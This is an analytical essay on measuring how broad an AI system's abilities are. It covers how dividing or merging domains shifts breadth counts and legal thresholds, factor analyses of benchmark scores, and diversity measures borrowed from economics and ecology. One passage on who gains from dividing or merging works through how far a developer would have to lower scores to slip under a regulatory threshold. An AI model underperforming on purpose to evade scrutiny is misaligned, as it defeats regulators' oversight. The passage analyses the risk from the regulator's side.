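In a later study, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, dividing an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. The suggested reason is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more they care about one than another. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages over large groups can't prove a bias in individuals, because such averages tend towards equal weights anyway.

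Their warning is a good reason for caution about the psychology, but it does little to help a regulator who consults a panel and will probably use its average. If that average moves towards equal weights, mathematics gains weight from having three entries, whatever each expert believes. The panel could instead weight the broad domains first and then divide each domain's weight among its parts, which would keep the total for mathematics fixed. But the earlier experiments that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen reanalysed also suggested that an attribute gets more weight when it appears higher in the tree. A subject might therefore gain weight simply from being listed as a broad domain.

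### Who gains from dividing or merging

Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could use a numerical threshold to avoid restrictions or closer scrutiny. If a threshold with legal consequences is a number of domains, a company that wants to stay below it has an incentive to ask for fewer, broader domains, because merging domains never raises the count. A campaigner who wants the rules to cover more systems has an incentive to ask for more, narrower ones, as does a company that wants to advertise its system as general.

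If the threshold were based on the share, each side would want some domains divided and others merged. To keep the example system's share under 90 per cent, its developer could argue that plane geometry, solid geometry and trigonometry are separate subjects. A campaigner could reply that contracts, torts and evidence are separate subjects too. Both divisions would match how schools and universities teach, but each would also favour the person who proposed it.

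Uuk and colleagues note that developers may also misrepresent what their systems can do in order to escape scrutiny, and the aggregation rule determines how far they must lower the scores. Suppose law is one domain with five parts, the system scores 90 in each, and every part must reach 75. Lowering the score in evidence law to 74 makes the whole domain fail, although the average is still about 87. If only the average had to reach 75, the developer would have to remove more than 75 points across the five parts. If the five parts are separate domains, the system loses only one domain when its evidence score drops. A regulator who worries about deliberate underperformance therefore has a reason to prefer a fine list, or at least to avoid combining a coarse one with a rule that every part must pass.

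Routine maintenance of the task list can also change which systems are legally covered. If an agency merged "recommending" economic policies with "advising" on them, every system that could do both would lose a point, and one exactly at the threshold would no longer be covered. The agency can't avoid this by freezing the list, because new products and technologies keep creating new tasks, as Uuk and colleagues point out. It could limit the effect by testing systems on both the old and the new list before a revision takes effect, and by deciding in advance whether the threshold moves. Similarly, Mouchel and colleagues recommend that exposure indices used in policy be published with the choices behind them and the results under the alternatives.

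### Can the threshold be reset to match the list?

If a finer list doubles the counts, the regulator can double the threshold and keep the rule equally strict, just as a speed limit stays the same when the signs change from miles to kilometres. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues made much the same point about "task" and "wide range" in the AI Act.

The reply works if the regulator divides every domain into the same number of parts and each system passes either all the parts of a domain or none. With three domains of five parts each, a threshold of 2 out of 3 becomes 10 out of 15, and no verdict changes.

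It stops working when systems are good at some parts of a domain and bad at others. The table compares the system from the beginning of this section (A) with two others. The passing score is still 75, and mathematics as a single domain passes if its average score does.

| System | Law | Medicine | Algebra | Statistics | Geometry | Average in mathematics | Passes out of 3 | Passes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
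| A | 90 | 80 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 60 | 77 | 3 | 3 |

On the list of three domains, a threshold of three includes systems A and C but not B. No threshold on the list of five selects only A and C. A threshold of five includes none of the systems, four includes A and B, and three includes all of them. This is because B ranks above C on the list of five but below it on the list of three, and changing the threshold can't change how either list ranks them.

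Dividing some domains more than others causes the same problem, even for systems with no weak spots within a domain. On the list of nine, where law has five entries and mathematics has three, a system that knows only law passes 5 of 9. One that has mastered medicine and mathematics but knows no law passes 4 of 9. On the list of three, the legal specialist passes one domain and the other system passes two. A threshold of "more than half" would therefore classify only the specialist as general on the list of nine, and only the broader system as general on the list of three.

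Real lists differ in both ways, so no fixed rate converts a result on one list into a result on another. In the figures from Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, all the agent benchmarks together cover a share of O\*NET's activities that is about one and a half times the share of job families they cover. For the software testing benchmark alone, the ratio is more than four.

How often the reply fails in practice depends on how uneven AI systems' abilities are. Paquin and Jain's results suggest that most language models perform fairly evenly across broad academic subjects, so resetting the threshold for those subjects might change few verdicts. Performance on narrower skills is less predictable. GPT-5 could transcribe speech but not keep a beat. It would pass hearing as a single domain with a bar of 5 points out of 10, but if the parts of hearing were separate domains, it would pass some and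 fail others.

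## Can data show where one domain ends and another begins?

A list of domains would be less arbitrary if test results determined the divisions. Law and mathematics, for example, are clearly distinct domains if some systems are good at law and bad at mathematics while others are the reverse. If every system that does well in one also does well in the other, they look like a single domain. An evaluator could test many systems and merge the domains whose scores rise and fall together.

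The usual measure is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that a system's score in one domain exactly predicts its score in the other, while 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other.

### How many domains are 56 subjects?

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computed these correlations between 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects, using the answers of 4,272 language models. It left out "miscellaneous" because that subject's questions have too little in common. The correlations run from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916, so a model that is good at one subject is nearly always good at the others.

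The participation ratio turns such correlations into an effective number of domains, meaning the number of fully distinct domains that a list amounts to once overlap is discounted. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies it to AI tests. The calculation starts with principal component analysis, which replaces the scores on n tests with n new dimensions that are uncorrelated with one another. Each dimension accounts for some amount of the variation between systems. If these amounts are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective number is

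d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

When all n dimensions account for equal amounts, d is n. When one dimension accounts for everything, d is 1.

If the scores on every test are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the λs add up to n, so the top of the fraction is n². The bottom equals the sum of all the squared correlations in the n-by-n table. That table contains n correlations of a test with itself, which are all 1, and n(n − 1) correlations between different tests. If each of those equals r, the formula becomes

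d = n² / (n + n(n − 1)r²)

If every pair of the 56 subjects had the median correlation of 0.916, the subjects would amount to 3,136 / 2,640, or about 1.2, domains. The true figure is probably a little higher because some pairs are much less correlated. But even if every pair had the lowest correlation in the data, 0.489, the subjects would amount to only about four domains.

A subject among the 56 could still be distinct, because the participation ratio summarizes the whole list and one separate domain hardly affects it. If 55 subjects correlated at 0.916 with one another and the last were completely unrelated to them, the effective number would rise only from 1.19 to 1.23.

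Models do rank differently in a few subjects. Xie and colleagues estimated a common ranking of the models and compared it with the ranking in each subject. The rankings in prehistory, clinical knowledge and professional psychology are almost identical to the common one, but the rank correlation is only 0.442 in college mathematics and 0.697 in "global facts", which asks for figures such as literacy rates. The rankings in abstract algebra and high school mathematics also differ from the common one. Some of this may be noise, since college mathematics has only about 100 questions and a model that knows a third of the answers can easily score five points too high or too low. But the differences affect the results, since 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places when Xie and colleagues forced all subjects to share one ranking.

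Merging subjects because they correlate can also hide differences that matter to a breadth count. Correlation depends on which systems do better than others, while a count depends on whether each system reaches the pass bar. For each marketing question, more than half of the models gave the right answer, but for most high school mathematics questions, fewer than half did. Even if the two subjects had a correlation of 1, many models could pass marketing and fail mathematics.

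### One factor, or eight

MMLU's questions are all multiple-choice, so scores on its subjects might correlate only because they share a format. Researchers have therefore analysed wider sets of tests, mostly by treating each model as a test-taker and applying factor analysis, which psychologists developed for people.

Early studies disagreed about which factors underlie models' test scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor behind all 12 of its tests, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

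Recent studies also disagree about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in 10 widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one accounts for 81.5 per cent across six kinds of creative work. But *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight factors, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) keeps five. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) keeps one factor for 12 benchmarks, four of which, including GDPval, imitate paid work.

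| Study | Models or model settings | Tests | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

The studies use different tests and different rules for deciding how many factors are real. Maimon and colleagues used a lenient rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single test does, and also required the factors to explain 85 per cent of the variance. Several of the others used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same shape. The number of factors it keeps therefore depends on sample size. With 96 rows, random data can produce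 fairly large factors by chance, so a real but modest factor may be rejected. Much weaker factors pass when there are thousands of models. Maimon and colleagues state that eight is not the only correct number of skills.

The eight factors also group tests differently from the usual lists of domains. Two question-answering tests fell under different factors, because one requires graduate-level reasoning and the other mostly requires finding evidence in a text. A mathematics test and a summarising test fell under the same factor, probably because both require exactness. An evaluator who used these factors as domains would have a very different list from MMLU's.

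A single factor can also be a side effect of choosing similar tests. Haznitrama and colleagues built a test from Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a grid of patterns. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. That figure comes from at most ten models, so it may not hold up, but it suggests that the 75 per cent describes the popular benchmarks better than everything models do.

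Zhu also ran a prediction test, which deserves wider use. He hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once with a plain average and once with three factors. For the four economic benchmarks, the average explained 77 per cent of the variance and the three factors explained 81 per cent. Zhu therefore found useful information beyond the single dimension that the factor analysis supported. The gain is small and disappears with a different family of prediction methods, but it applied to most of the other benchmarks too. The fact that only one factor passed the test in the factor analysis therefore doesn't establish that there is only one ability.

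Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests what the extra information might be. The first component in its analysis accounts for about half the variance in scores across a large collection of benchmarks. The second, which is only borderline significant, is associated with good results on tasks that an AI agent carries out in several steps and poor results in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. This component probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on at least as much as any natural division between skills.

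### The sample of systems

The strongest objection to dividing domains by correlation is that the correlations depend on which systems are measured. The table shows six invented systems.

| System | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Small model A | 30 | 40 |
| Small model B | 40 | 30 |
| Large model A | 80 | 90 |
| Large model B | 90 | 80 |
| Law specialist | 90 | 25 |
| Mathematics specialist | 25 | 90 |

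Among the first four systems, the correlation between law and mathematics is 0.92, about the same as the median for MMLU's subjects. It comes entirely from the difference between small and large models. Within each size, the model that is better at law is worse at mathematics. Adding the two specialists lowers the correlation to 0.06 and raises the effective number of domains from 1.08 to 1.99, even though the subjects are the same.

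Real samples contain many closely related models and few specialised ones. About 98 per cent of the models in Xie and colleagues' data are community variants, which hobbyists and small companies make by adjusting or merging a few base models. Seventeen of the top 20 have names from a single series, whose results other users of the leaderboard had questioned. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that such variants make results look more precise than they are and bias the apparent structure towards the dominant model families.

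Removing near-copies is of limited help. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, discarded those that were too similar, and got much the same results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591. *AGC-Bench* likewise found a stable factor when it repeatedly drew 60 of its 83 models at random. These checks are reassuring about duplicates, but they can't show what would happen with a different kind of system, because every smaller sample comes from the same pool.

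Model size also makes scores on different tasks correlate. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning tasks, and 0.48 after removing the part of each score that size could predict. The largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared, and Kearns argues that it mostly stands in for size. His preferred statistical model includes size explicitly and replaces that factor with two of similar importance, at 41 and 36 per cent. But he gets nearly the same split when he leaves size out and only rescales the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, so the rescaling seems to cause the split.

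It is also unclear whether the effect of size should be removed. If a larger network really does get better at law and mathematics together, the two have something in common, and removing the effect of size discards that information. The reason to remove it is to find out whether the skills can vary separately in models of the same size. An average correlation of 0.48 is low enough for them to do so considerably.

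Release date has a similar effect, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering many years of models therefore tend to correlate more. Zhu estimated how scores on each benchmark rise with release date, subtracted that trend, and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5, so there may be no real fall. When Zhu used only one entry for each base model, the share started at 90.2 per cent and fell by 24.1 points.

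Krakauer did the same for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and the participation ratio rose from 1.23 to 1.61. A large common dimension therefore remains in both studies after the adjustment. Zhu points out that adjusting for date also removes real progress, because newer models have better training methods.

Shared training text could explain much of the remaining correlation between scores. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet pages, which contain law, medicine, history and mathematics together. A developer who collects more pages gets more text on all of these subjects, so scores in them rise together even if the skills have nothing else in common. Krakauer raises this possibility, but test scores alone can't show whether it is correct. Someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different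 mixtures of subjects, such as with and without legal text, and see which scores changed.

Two skills can correlate in one sample of AI systems and separate in another, as specialized systems show most clearly. Among language models, skill at chess might well rise together with skill at law and mathematics. But chess programs play superbly and cannot answer legal questions, so chess and law are separable. Epoch AI makes the same point about AlphaGo, which beat everyone at Go but could not attempt anything else. A high correlation between two skills therefore shows only that developers have not separated them in the systems sampled. They might still be able to build a system that has one skill without the other.

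The correlations are still useful for prediction. If a new model is another language model trained in the usual way, its results in ten subjects predict its results in most of the others well, and an evaluator with little money could reasonably test only those ten. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty. They say a single number can't really capture what a model can do, but it predicts many benchmark scores well. It would be a mistake to rely on the same shortcut for a system trained in a new way.

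### Transfer in training

Another way to divide domains is to ask whether training a model on one improves its performance in another. If training on chemistry makes a model better at physics, the two domains share something a developer can use. If it doesn't, the developer has to train the model on each separately.

Correlations between test scores can't show whether two subjects belong to one domain, because a developer who trains a model on both gets high scores in both, whether or not learning one helps with the other. To test for this transfer, a researcher could train one copy of a model on chemistry and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare the two in physics. The researcher would also have to train on physics and test in chemistry, since transfer may be stronger in one direction. Mathematics, for example, may help with physics more than physics helps with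 mathematics. The result would be a matter of degree and might differ between models, so someone would still have to decide how much transfer is enough to count two subjects as one domain.

Epoch AI describes the two extremes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for a contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while several of Google's Gemini models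 showed the opposite pattern.

This is weak evidence about transfer. Nobody outside the companies knows how much effort went into each skill, and a modest gain in mathematics from training on code would be hard to see when the comparison is with rivals that trained on mathematics directly. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether general capability still predicts the scores. That would be a better test, although it is hard to know what a model has seen in training.

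### Shared mechanisms

Two skills might also count as one domain if the same parts of a system produce them. Neurologists have long used this kind of reasoning. Some patients with brain damage understand speech but can hardly produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little, so the two abilities must depend at least partly on different parts of the brain.

A researcher can deliberately damage a neural network. They could find the parts that are active when a model does arithmetic, switch them off, and test whether it can still write code. If both skills fail, the researcher also has to test a third skill that should have survived, to check that the whole model isn't broken. Kearns calls such interventions the natural next step because his own data are observational and can't show what causes a score.

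Krakauer tries to infer mechanisms from scores alone. After removing the first component, he found that seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks were negative and that the ten averaged −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialised groups of skills beneath the general factor. But with five benchmarks, the average would be about −1/4 even without such groups, because the benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component. Whatever is left of a model's scores after that component is removed must therefore add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others.

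The pattern within those ten correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. But the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 among models from the year to March 2024 to 0.13 among those from the following six months, with only seven or eight models in each period. If the grouping reflected separate mechanisms inside the networks, it should be more stable.

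### Human purposes

People also separate domains because they need them for different purposes, regardless of the scores. Models rank almost identically in prehistory and clinical knowledge, so a list built on correlations would merge them. That list would be of no use to a hospital, which needs to know whether a system is safe to consult about patients, because errors about prehistory don't affect their care.

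The evidence for a division of this kind comes from the people who use the results rather than from the systems. An evaluator would find out who they are, what they decide with the results, and whether separate scores for two domains would change their decisions. Licences are a rough guide, since a society that licenses doctors and lawyers separately has decided that competence in one field does not substitute for competence in the other. Zhu recommends continuing to report the economic benchmarks on public leaderboards separately because buyers and regulators read them, even though these benchmarks do not form a factor of their own.

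However, people divide domains for different purposes. A hospital may want cardiology and dermatology listed separately, while a publisher choosing a system to check manuscripts may need only "medicine". Neither is wrong about medicine, and more test results would not make them agree.

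## Is there a measure of breadth that dividing domains does not change?

A breadth count rises when an evaluator divides a domain that a system has passed, even if the parts are nearly the same. A better measure would keep its value when the parts are identical and change only slightly when they are nearly identical. For example, O\*NET lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as two tasks, but together they would count about as much as one. Dividing medicine into surgery and psychiatry could still change the result, because a system may be good at one and bad at the other.

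### Options, candidates and species

Economists met this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three plausible axioms and proved that counting the options is the only way to compare sets of options that satisfies all three. Roughly, the axioms are that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than one, and that adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more.

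Suppose one commuter can travel only by train and another only by red car. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If each also gets a blue car, they are still equally free by the third axiom, even though the second commuter's options differ only in colour.

So the third axiom is the one that excludes similarity. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, use a related axiom and attribute the same result to it. They count only "essential" options, those whose removal would reduce a person's freedom. This doesn't help with exact duplicates, because a person can lose either one without becoming less free, so neither is essential and neither is counted. Their rule can also rank one set above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

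A measure of breadth that does not change when a domain is duplicated cannot satisfy all three axioms. The third is the obvious one to drop, because passing a new domain called "agreements" should add less to the breadth of a system that has mastered contract law than to that of a system that has mastered medicine.

Elections have a similar problem with duplicate candidates. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to divide her supporters, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. He calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. His criterion is that removing one clone should not change whether a member of the group wins or, if none does, which outsider wins.

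When each voter has one vote, candidates who are near-copies of each other take votes from each other. Under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower, a candidate gains from a near-copy ranked just below. A breadth count resembles the Borda rule in this respect, because adding near-copies of a domain raises the count of every system that passes it.

Other economists measured the diversity of a collection by how different its members are. In Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992), each object adds, roughly, its distance from the nearest object already in the collection, so an exact copy adds nothing. The total can depend on the order in which objects are added. Suppose the first subject counts as 1, mathematics and chemistry are 1 apart, and physics is 0.5 from each. Adding mathematics, physics and chemistry in that order gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, but adding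 physics last gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Weitzman's measure uses the larger total.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, measure the diversity of a set by adding up the values of all the attributes that at least one member has. If "recommending" and "advising" both require knowledge of economics and clear writing, a system that can do both tasks gets credit for each attribute once. But someone has to list and value the attributes, and could divide "clear writing" into smaller attributes as freely as others divide mathematics into smaller domains.

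### Discounting for similarity

Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the usual ecological indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their own formula needs a weight wᵢ for each species, which is its share of the community, and a similarity Zᵢⱼ for each pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The weights add up to 1. The formula comes in several "orders", which differ in how much they emphasise rare species. For order 2, it is

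D = 1 / (the sum of wᵢZᵢⱼwⱼ over all i and j)

The sum is the average similarity between two individuals drawn at random from the community. If n species have equal weights and nothing in common, D is n, so D is an effective number of species. The same formula works for domains.

Suppose two unrelated domains, A and B, have a weight of 1/2 each. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so D is 2. If we divide B into two identical parts and give all three entries a weight of 1/3, A paired with itself contributes 1/9 and the four pairings within B contribute 4/9. The sum is then 5/9, and D falls to 1.8. If the two parts instead share B's old weight equally, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The sum is then 1/4 + 4/16 = 1/2, and D stays at 2.

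Accounting for similarity therefore keeps D unchanged only if the parts also share the weight of the whole. If every domain on the list had equal weight, dividing B into nine identical parts would lower D to 1.22, because nine of the ten entries would then be B. The plain count errs in the other direction, rising from 2 to 10.

The participation ratio, which Krakauer applied to AI tests, is the same formula with equal weights and with squared correlations as the similarities. It therefore has the same flaw, and adding copies of one test can lower it.

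When an ecologist reclassifies one species of frog as two, the number of frogs doesn't change, so the new species automatically divide the old one's weight between them. In one of Leinster and Cobbold's examples, three unrelated species make up 10, 30 and 60 per cent of a community, and the largest turns out to be two species of 30 per cent each. D rises from 2.17 to 3.57 if the two new species count as unrelated, but only to 2.26 if their similarity is 0.9. An evaluator of AI systems has no population to count and must get the weights from somewhere else.

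### Choosing the weights that give the highest value

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by reporting the highest D that any set of weights can produce. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, proved that if similarity is symmetric, this maximum is the same for every order, and at least one set of weights reaches it for all orders. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose an order either.

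In the example with A and B, dividing B into two parts with a similarity of 1 leaves the maximum at 2. If their similarity is 0.9, the maximum is 2.05. With ten such parts it is 2.10, and it stays below 2.12 however many there are.

To apply this to an AI system, an evaluator would keep only the domains the system passes, assign each pair a similarity and calculate the maximum. Passing another domain can then never lower the result. If the domains were weighted equally instead, a system that had passed A and one part of B would drop from 2 to 1.8 when it passed the other part.

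The table uses the earlier example of a system that scored 90 in law, 80 in medicine, 95 in algebra, 90 in statistics and 40 in geometry. The pass bar is still 75, and mathematics passes when counted as a single domain because its average score meets the bar. The last column assumes a similarity of 0.8 between parts of the same subject and 0 between different subjects.

| Domains on the list | Breadth count | Breadth share | Maximum D |
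|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and mathematics | 3 | 100% | 3.00 |
| The same, with mathematics in three parts | 4 | 80% | 3.11 |
| The same, with law in five parts as well | 8 | 89% | 3.30 |

The count more than doubles, while D rises by a tenth. On the longest list, the count also oddly ranks a system that knows only law, which passes five domains, above one that knows only medicine and mathematics, which passes four. D corrects this ranking, with values of 1.19 for the law system and 2.15 for the other.

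Dividing a domain can still change D, depending on how the pass bar is applied. If every part of mathematics had to pass, the system would fail mathematics as a single domain, and dividing mathematics would raise D from 2.00 to 3.11. D also barely reflects the weakness in geometry. With a similarity of 0.8, passing geometry would add only 0.04 to D, although scores of 95 in algebra and 40 in geometry suggest that the two are not very similar for this system.

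Adding a domain can even leave the maximum unchanged. If physics has a similarity of 0.5 to both mathematics and chemistry, and those two have a similarity of 0 to each other, the maximum is 2 with or without physics. Weitzman's measure gives 2.5 for all three with the corresponding distances, so two reasonable formulas can give different results even when the evaluator has settled how similar the subjects are.

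Leinster and Meckes defend the zero weight with the example of a forest that has one species of oak and eleven of pine, all equally common. They argue that removing one pine species makes pine less dominant, so the forest's diversity should rise. Anyone who thinks the distinction between two species matters more, they say, should give them a lower similarity. That is a fair answer, but it means an evaluator who wants physics to count has to adjust the similarities until it does.

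Another approach is to give each test a fixed weight and take a weighted average. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) do this for AI benchmarks in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, calculating the weights from the distances between tasks. They also found a conflict within the requirement. Suppose a list has law, algebra and two nearly identical statistics tests, and similar tests share one entry's weight. Law gets 1/2 and mathematics gets 1/2, which is split into 1/4 for algebra and 1/8 for each statistics test. If the three mathematics tests then become almost indistinguishable, algebra still has twice the weight of each statistics test.

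No rule can therefore always keep the total weight of a group of near-copies the same and also treat near-copies alike. Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up part of the first demand. They require that near-copies have nearly equal weights and that adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of distant tasks.

### Where the similarities could come from

All these methods need a table of similarities or distances, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the user to supply. They point to research on transfer learning, which includes many proposed measures of the distance between tasks. Correlations between test scores can also fill the table, though they depend on which systems are in the sample.

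The simplest source of similarities is a taxonomy with levels. Leinster and Meckes suggest, for example, a similarity of 0.8 for species of the same genus, 0.5 for species of the same family but different genera, and 0 otherwise. An evaluator could likewise assign 0.8 to *SuperGPQA* subfields of the same field and 0.5 to those that share only a discipline. These similarities also make the maximum quick to calculate. The general method checks every subset of the list, which took a few seconds for 25 entries, but for MMLU's 57 subjects it would have to check about 10¹⁷ subsets.

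Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no standard way to assign similarities, but reply that diversity depends on which characteristics matter to the user. Strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical across the whole genome, but differ much more in the genes that determine how the immune system recognises them. A vaccine researcher should compare those genes. Similarly, a hospital and a publisher could reasonably use different similarities for branches of medicine.

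The choice of similarities can reverse a ranking. Leinster and Cobbold compare butterflies in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with those nearer the ground. If all species count as unrelated, the diversity D is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 below. If species in the same genus instead have a similarity of 0.5, D is 2.4 in the canopy and 2.8 below, because most of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus.

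They admit that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but with their data any value above about 0.2 puts the lower forest ahead. Someone who is sure that species of the same genus are at least that similar can accept the ranking without settling on an exact figure.

### Weights fixed outside the list

Weighting occupations by employment or wages removes the need to measure similarities between them, because an occupation's total weight stays the same when it is divided. But this measures share of the economy rather than breadth, so a system competent in one very large occupation could score higher than one competent in twenty small ones.

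Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid lists of human work altogether. They score an agent on every environment that a computer program could generate, where an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The score is

Υ = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ) over all environments μ

V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

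Nobody can raise a score here by dividing a domain, because every environment is already included and the length of its program determines its weight. But that length depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. A machine with a built-in instruction for chess could generate a chess environment from a few bits, while another might need thousands. The difference in weights is limited, because a program for one machine can run on another if a translator of fixed length is added. Yet a translator of only 100 bits allows weights to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Choosing the simplest machine doesn't solve the problem, because measuring a machine's simplicity would also require a reference machine.

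The measure is also impractical, because no algorithm can calculate K for every environment. It fits breadth poorly because a program that simulated a hospital would be enormously long, so treating patients would count for almost nothing next to playing noughts and crosses. Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The rejection seems right for a measure of breadth, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations and gives no reason to care less about complicated work.

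### Difficulty instead of domains

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines generality by task difficulty instead of by counting domains. Under its definition, a system is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty. A system that solves some very hard problems but fails easy ones has low generality, whatever the problems are about.

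If ψ(h) is the system's success rate on problems of difficulty h, the definitions are

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality: 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero when the curve is a single step, meaning the system always succeeds up to some difficulty and always fails beyond it. The four invented systems below all have a capability of 5 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

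| Problems the system solves | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| All up to level 5, none above | 0 | infinite |
| All up to level 3, half from 3 to 7, none above | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half at every level | 5 | 0.2 |
| None up to level 5, all above | 7.1 | 0.14 |

A system that has mastered law but knows no medicine would be in the third row if half the questions at each level were about law and half about medicine. Its specialisation lowers its score even if nobody has sorted the questions by domain.

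The same thing happened in a real test, in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability, but their generality was lower than most people's. They solved difficult series of that type but missed easy ones of other types.

High generality doesn't imply high capability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty level 1 and nothing harder also has infinite generality, so an evaluator has to report capability as well. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate the two deliberately, so that an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things counts as general.

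They also want generality not to depend on how many questions come from each domain, but their formula doesn't fully achieve this. Suppose an evaluator divides law into nine domains, leaves medicine as one, and draws the same number of questions from each of the ten at every difficulty level. The legal specialist now succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. Its spread falls from 5 to 3, and its generality rises from 0.2 to 0.33. A rescaled version of the measure, which runs from −1 to 1, gives any flat curve a 0, so this specialist's score stays the same. But if the specialist could also answer easy medical questions, dividing law would still change its rescaled score.

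The result depends on the difficulty scale too. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. They first measured a flower's difficulty by how many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they instead used the number of conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, and the most capable program changed as well.

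The choice of difficulty scale could matter more for language models. On a scale based on what people find hard, counting letters is very easy, so GPT-4's failure to do it lowers its generality. On a scale based on the results of similar language models, counting letters would be hard, and the same failure would lower its generality much less.

### When it helps to move the choice

Each of these methods replaces the choice of a list of domains with another choice, which may be harder to defend. MMLU's 57 subjects form 1,596 pairs, and a company that wanted a lower score could argue that each pair is more similar. If a fixed rule derives the similarities from a taxonomy, people can dispute only two or three numbers and where each subject belongs in the taxonomy.

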